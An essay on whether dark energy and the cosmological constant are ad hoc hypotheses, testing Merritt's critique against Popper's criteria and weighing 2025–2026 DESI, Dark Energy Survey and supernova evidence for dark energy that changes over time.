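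In 1998 both teams reported that distant supernovae were fainter than they would be if gravity had been slowing the expansion, which meant that the expansion was speeding up. The teams' leaders received the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics (Schilling, 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*).

Cosmologists responded by adding dark energy. In general relativity, both energy and pressure affect gravity, and a substance with energy density ε and pressure p slows the expansion in proportion to ε + 3p, or ε(1 + 3w), where w is p/ε. Matter has almost no pressure, so its w is about 0. The cosmological constant has a w of −1, so it contributes −2ε and speeds the expansion up. With 30 per cent matter and 70 per cent cosmological constant, the sum today is 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1. Matter was denser in the past, while the constant's density has stayed the same, so the expansion was slowing until the two effects balanced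 at a redshift of about 0.67, roughly six billion years ago.

### Merritt's case against dark energy

In his 2017 paper, Merritt argues that cosmologists used dark energy to save a refuted prediction. The standard model of the time implied that the universe's expansion was slowing, but observations showed that it was accelerating. Cosmologists then assumed a fluid with whatever properties would produce that acceleration. Merritt compares the fluid's negative pressure to the negative mass that eighteenth-century chemists gave phlogiston, the substance that burning supposedly released, to explain why some metals gain weight when they burn.

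Merritt names two other repairs and considers both falsifiable. Physicists could change Einstein's theory of gravity, and laboratory experiments or measurements in the Solar System might then contradict the new theory. Or they could give up the assumption that matter is spread evenly. If the Earth lay near the centre of an unusually empty region some three billion light years in size, distant supernovae would look too faint even if the expansion of the universe were not accelerating. Counts of galaxies or an uneven microwave background could refute that idea.

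His strongest point is that a dark energy free to vary with time can fit any expansion history. In a flat universe with 30 per cent matter, the expansion rate H, compared with today's rate H₀, obeys this equation:

(H/H₀)² = 0.3(1 + z)³ + X

Here X is the density of dark energy at redshift z, as a fraction of today's critical density. We can calculate X by subtraction for any value of H. The last two rows of the table use a rate that nobody would expect, instead of the rate expected if dark energy is constant.

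| Redshift | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion rate with a constant | 1 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Dark energy needed | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| An erratic expansion rate | 1 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| Dark energy needed | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

The calculation works the same way as the one for dark matter halos and gives the same result. In this general form, dark energy makes the theory harder to refute, so adding it breaks Popper's 1934 rule. Merritt also doubts that any single experiment could decide whether dark energy exists, because nobody agrees on what it is.

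But the standard model contains a cosmological constant, for which X must be the same at every redshift, so the erratic history in the table would refute it. Merritt acknowledges that a cosmological constant adds only one number to the equations. His argument that dark energy can fit anything does not apply to it.

### Was the constant a new idea?

Einstein added the cosmological constant to his equations in 1917 to allow a universe that neither expands nor contracts. After astronomers discovered the expansion, most cosmologists set the constant to zero. The equations permit other values, so zero was only a convenient assumption. On this view, the supernova observations refuted that assumption but not general relativity.

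Some cosmologists had already argued for a cosmological constant before the supernova announcements. After a galaxy survey contradicted the simplest cold dark matter model in 1990, the British cosmologist George Efstathiou and two colleagues argued that a constant could supply as much as 80 per cent of the critical density. Theirs remained a minority view. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes how Joshua Frieman, an American cosmologist, and a colleague planned a workshop on "missing energy" in 1997. Only a few dozen people signed up at first, but many more wanted to come after the supernova announcements.

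The expansion of a flat universe with 20 per cent matter and 80 per cent cosmological constant must be speeding up, and Efstathiou and his colleagues proposed such a universe without using supernovae. The 1998 supernova result is therefore use-novel for their hypothesis and supports it. Merritt is right that most cosmologists raised the constant from zero only because of the supernovae. But Worrall later proposed asking whether anyone needed the evidence to construct the hypothesis, and no one needed the supernovae to construct this one.

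Adding the constant also gave the theory less flexibility than Merritt's account suggests. In a flat universe, the matter density fixes the constant, because the two must add up to the critical density. Apart from today's expansion rate, the expansion history then depends on one adjustable number. The same is true of a curved universe with matter and no constant, so replacing that model with the flat one added no freedom. It did add the assumption that space is flat, which observers could test.

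The constant's size is harder to defend. If the constant is the energy of empty space, rough estimates of its size from quantum theory are too large by many orders of magnitude, so cosmologists have to take its value from observations.

### Later tests of the constant

Once the early data had fixed the constant, later measurements could contradict it. The table lists the main ones.

| Date | Measurement | Result | Severity as a test of the constant |
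|---|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | Apparent size of the first microwave peak | Space is close to flat | Severe |
| 2005 | Peak in galaxy clustering | At the predicted separation | Fairly severe |
| 2025 | Lensing of the microwave background | Close to the predicted strength | Severe, but it also tests dark matter |
| 2026 | Share of matter, from supernovae alone | 0.310, against 0.305 from the microwave background | Fairly severe, but on largely familiar data |
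| 2026 | w, if it may take any fixed value | −0.981 | Severe, except against changes that average out |
| 2026 | Dark Energy Survey against the microwave background | 2.8σ apart | Severe, and a possible failure |

The first microwave peak tested whether space is flat. Physicists can calculate the length of sound waves in the early universe, so the waves' apparent size shows how space is curved. With 30 per cent matter and no cosmological constant, space would be strongly curved and the peak would appear at a much smaller angle than astronomers measured. The clustering peak tests the constant because astronomers need the expansion history to turn redshifts into distances, and lensing tests it because a constant slows the clumping of matter.

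Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined two earlier collections into the largest set of supernovae so far, 2,884 in all, and reanalysed them consistently. They hid the results from themselves until they had tested their method on simulated supernovae. Assuming a flat universe with a cosmological constant, they found that matter makes up 0.310 ± 0.012 of the critical density. For comparison, *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (Efstathiou 2026) gives 0.3052 ± 0.0063 from the microwave background.

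If every matter share between 0.1 and 0.5, the range Camilleri and colleagues allowed, had been equally likely, the chance of agreement to within the combined uncertainty of 0.013 would have been about 6.5 per cent. If dark energy is constant, the chance was 68 per cent, so Popper's ratio is about 10. But most of these supernovae had appeared in earlier analyses, so by 2026 cosmologists expected rough agreement. The two earlier collections had given somewhat higher matter shares, which agreed less well with the microwave background.

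The last two results in the table come from the Dark Energy Survey, which photographed about an eighth of the sky from Chile between 2013 and 2019. Abbott and colleagues combined its measurements of galaxy clustering and lensing with other data and let w take any fixed value. They found −0.981, which was not significantly better than −1 at fitting the data. When they kept the cosmological constant and combined all the survey's own methods, the results differed from those of the microwave background by 2.8σ, a difference that chance would produce about once in 200 tries. This could be a statistical accident, a measurement error or the first sign that the constant is wrong.

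### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton objects that Merritt's test is too crude. It classifies each part of the model as either conventional or factual, and it puts dark matter and dark energy in the same class. Norton thinks an adequate account of evidence should reach different verdicts on the two. He would ask how far the evidence leaves each claim underdetermined, meaning that other claims would fit the evidence equally well. Underdetermination comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no test misses.

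The objection is fair by Merritt's test, which asked whether a hypothesis was added to save the theory from a failed prediction and whether anything could refute it. In their vaguest forms, dark matter and dark energy were both added for that reason, and both can fit almost any observation.

Popper's third requirement does better because it depends on what happened after a hypothesis entered the theory. Cold dark matter predicted the clustering peak, and the Bullet Cluster supports it in a test that doesn't involve dark energy. The cosmological constant has also passed several severe tests, but most of them tested it together with dark matter. Freely varying dark energy hasn't passed any severe tests. These verdicts are a matter of degree because some tests are more severe than others.

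But the requirement does not fully answer Norton. Suppose dark energy is really a field whose w stays within a hundredth of −1. It would have passed every test the constant has passed, so we could not use the third requirement to choose between them. Popper could prefer the constant because it rules out more, but that would not show how many alternatives the evidence has eliminated. To answer Norton's question, we also have to list the surviving alternatives, for instance by giving the range of w that the data still allow.

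### Letting dark energy change

Cosmologists usually describe a changing dark energy with a formula that dates from 2001:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here w₀ is the value of w today, when a = 1, and wₐ sets how much it has changed. If w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0, the formula gives the cosmological constant. Any observation that would refute the formula would therefore refute the constant too, but some would refute only the constant. By Popper's standard, then, replacing the constant with the formula loses content. It loses less than Merritt's freely varying fluid does, because two numbers cannot fit every history. If the density of matter is known, measurements at two redshifts fix w₀ and wₐ, and a measurement at a third can contradict the formula.

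Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, applied the formula to the complete Dark Energy Survey. They used its supernovae, its clustering peak, and its measurements of galaxy positions and lensing. The result was w₀ = −0.84 ± 0.10 and wₐ = −0.44, with an uncertainty of nearly 0.6. At a = 0.5, when the universe was half its present size, the formula gives:

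w = −0.84 − 0.44 × 0.5 = −1.06

The value of w crosses −1 when 0.44(1 − a) = 0.16, at a = 0.64, or a redshift of 0.57. For each per cent that the universe expands, the density of dark energy changes by −3(1 + w) per cent, so it rises while w is below −1 and falls afterwards.

| Redshift | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1 |
| w | −1.17 | −1.06 | −1 | −0.84 |
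| Density compared with today | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1 |

In this history, the values of w above and below −1 roughly cancel, so a fit with a fixed w can give almost exactly −1 even if dark energy changes.

In the simplest models, a single ordinary field supplies dark energy, and w cannot cross −1. Models that allow the crossing are more complicated, and some of them change the law of gravity or make dark energy interact with dark matter. The formula does not explain why w should change, so Lakatos would probably have called it ad hoc in his third sense, meaning that it is not part of any research programme's plan. The survey's own data also do not establish a crossing, because the uncertainty in wₐ is too large.

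### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Interest in the formula grew because of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. DESI measures the clustering peak at many redshifts and uses it to measure distances. In March 2025 its team presented results from three years of data. Combined with microwave background and supernova data, these results favoured dark energy that is now weakening.

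The strength of the preference for changing dark energy over a constant depended on which supernovae were used. The table gives the preference that Camilleri and colleagues report for three supernova collections, each combined with DESI and the microwave background. The last column gives the results after other astronomers reanalysed the supernovae.

| Supernova collection | DESI's first release | DESI's second release (2025) | After reanalysis |
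|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The preference for changing dark energy fell most in the combination that uses the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae. Astronomers improved the calibration between telescopes and replaced an approximate formula for the dimming effect of dust with the exact one. The result from the supernovae alone changed by less than 0.2σ, but the combined preference fell by a whole σ, because it depends on small differences between the data sets. For the other two supernova collections, a new estimate of the masses of the galaxies in which the supernovae exploded raised the combined preference in one case and lowered it in the other. The three collections now agree much better than they did in 2025, but the strongest evidence for changing dark energy has weakened.

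Critics including Efstathiou had already complained that the difference in brightness between nearby and distant supernovae was not the same in Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey, even for supernovae included in both. Defenders replied that most of the discrepancy came from better models and from corrections for supernovae too faint to be seen. The Dark Energy Survey missed fewer of these, so it needed smaller corrections.

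The 2,884 supernovae, combined with the clustering peak and the microwave background, give w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. The preference for change is 3.3σ, but Camilleri and colleagues report that the Bayesian evidence is weak. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. With two extra parameters, 3.3σ means the best values make the data about 1,000 times more probable than the constant does. But the analysis allowed w₀ from −3 to −0.4 and wₐ from −3 to 2, and only about 1/650 of that area fits the data. Averaged over the whole area, changing dark energy makes the data only about one and a half times as probable as the constant does. A theory that had predicted values near −0.86 and −0.60 in advance would have made the data nearly 1,000 times as probable as the constant does.

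The Dark Energy Survey's own data differ from the constant by 2.2σ, which chance would produce about once in 36 tries. Adding DESI and the microwave background raises this to 3.0σ. Abbott and colleagues also left out one kind of measurement at a time:

| Data left out | Difference from the constant |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0σ |
| Supernovae | 2.6σ |
| Clustering peak | 2.4σ |
| Galaxy positions and lensing | 3.2σ |
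| Microwave background | 2.3σ |

No single measurement produces the signal. An error in the supernova calibration, for example, cannot explain the 2.6σ that remains when the supernova data are left out. But none of these figures is close to 5σ, the usual standard for a discovery.

Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was very convinced by DESI's result. Efstathiou, who had proposed a large cosmological constant in 1990, said that the team put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he was even more confident that its interpretation was wrong.

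### Other ways to remove the discrepancy

Even if the discrepancy is real, changing dark energy is only one way to remove it. As with Uranus, each explanation gives up a different assumption:

- Space may be slightly curved. When Camilleri and colleagues kept the constant and dropped the assumption of flatness, their data preferred a small curvature at 2.6σ.
- Supernovae may have changed over time. The same analysis found signs, at about 3σ, that the right correction for a supernova's colour depends on its redshift. Allowing for this shifts the measured acceleration by about as much as the whole statistical uncertainty.
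- Atoms may have formed at a slightly different time in the early universe, which would change the length of the ruler. *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (2026) let the data decide this history and still found a preference for changing dark energy. Once dark energy could change, the data agreed with the standard history of atoms.

The third explanation therefore looks weaker than changing dark energy, while the other two remain possible.

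Astronomers have had two chances to see whether changing dark energy explains something it was not designed to explain. The first concerns today's expansion rate. One large collaboration measures 73.5 ± 0.8 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years) using nearby stars and supernovae. The standard model fitted to the microwave background gives 67.2 ± 0.4, a difference of about 7σ. A rival group gets about 70 with a larger error, so astronomers still dispute how serious the conflict is.

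Efstathiou argues that letting dark energy change over time does not help resolve the conflict. The conflict already appears in the true brightness of supernovae, which astronomers measure in nearby galaxies without assuming any expansion history. Using one such calibration, he gets an expansion rate of 75.0 ± 1.1 with constant dark energy and 74.7 ± 1.1 with the changing dark energy that DESI's data favour.

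Abbott and colleagues found that changing dark energy does not reduce the discrepancy in the clumping of matter either.

### Did one data set predict the next?

The 2026 results look impressively consistent:

| Data | w₀ | wₐ |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Energy Survey alone | −0.84 | −0.44 |
| The same, with DESI | −0.84 | −0.53 |
| The same, with DESI and the microwave background | −0.82 | −0.63 |
| 2,884 supernovae, clustering peak and microwave background | −0.86 | −0.60 |

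But the data in the first three rows are cumulative, and the fourth row contains most of the same supernovae. The older supernova collections overlap too. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (2026) reports that 1,363 of Union3's 2,087 supernovae are also in Pantheon+. Agreement among the three collections therefore does not count as three separate tests. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) analyses them jointly and allows for correlations between them, which is better than treating them as independent.

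DESI's two releases also overlap, because the second covers three years of data, including the year in the first. With each supernova collection, the preference for changing dark energy rose by about 0.3σ between the first release and the second. If the first result had been a fluke, the extra galaxies would probably have weakened it, so the rise is mild evidence for change.

The fairest test so far is the Dark Energy Survey's final measurement of galaxy positions and lensing, because the 2025 result did not rely on it. By itself, the measurement differs from a cosmological constant by only 1.0σ. Adding it to the other data lowered the preference for changing dark energy from 3.2σ to 3.0σ. But it tightened the overall limits on w₀ and wₐ by only about 10 per cent, so it would have had little effect whichever hypothesis was true. The test was therefore not severe, and changing dark energy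 neither passed nor failed it.

The European Space Agency's Euclid telescope could provide the data for a severe test. *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel 2026) describes the images, spectra and catalogues of about a billion objects that the Euclid team released on 12 November 2026. This release does not yet test dark energy, because the lensing measurements and other products that cosmologists need will follow in June 2027.

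Supporters of changing dark energy could state now that w₀ is −0.86, wₐ is −0.60 and matter makes up 0.305 of the critical density. The ratio of the expansion rate at redshift 0.5 to today's rate would then be about 0.9 per cent higher than in the best-fitting model with a cosmological constant. A test would have to measure this ratio to about 0.3 per cent to separate the two models at 3σ. Analysts would also have to leave out any sky that Euclid shares with the earlier surveys, as Abbott and colleagues did with the 1,000 square degrees that their survey shares with DESI. If the new data matched the stated values and contradicted the constant, changing dark energy would have passed its first new and severe test. If its supporters instead add Euclid's data to the existing data and fit w₀ and wₐ again, a good match will count for much less.
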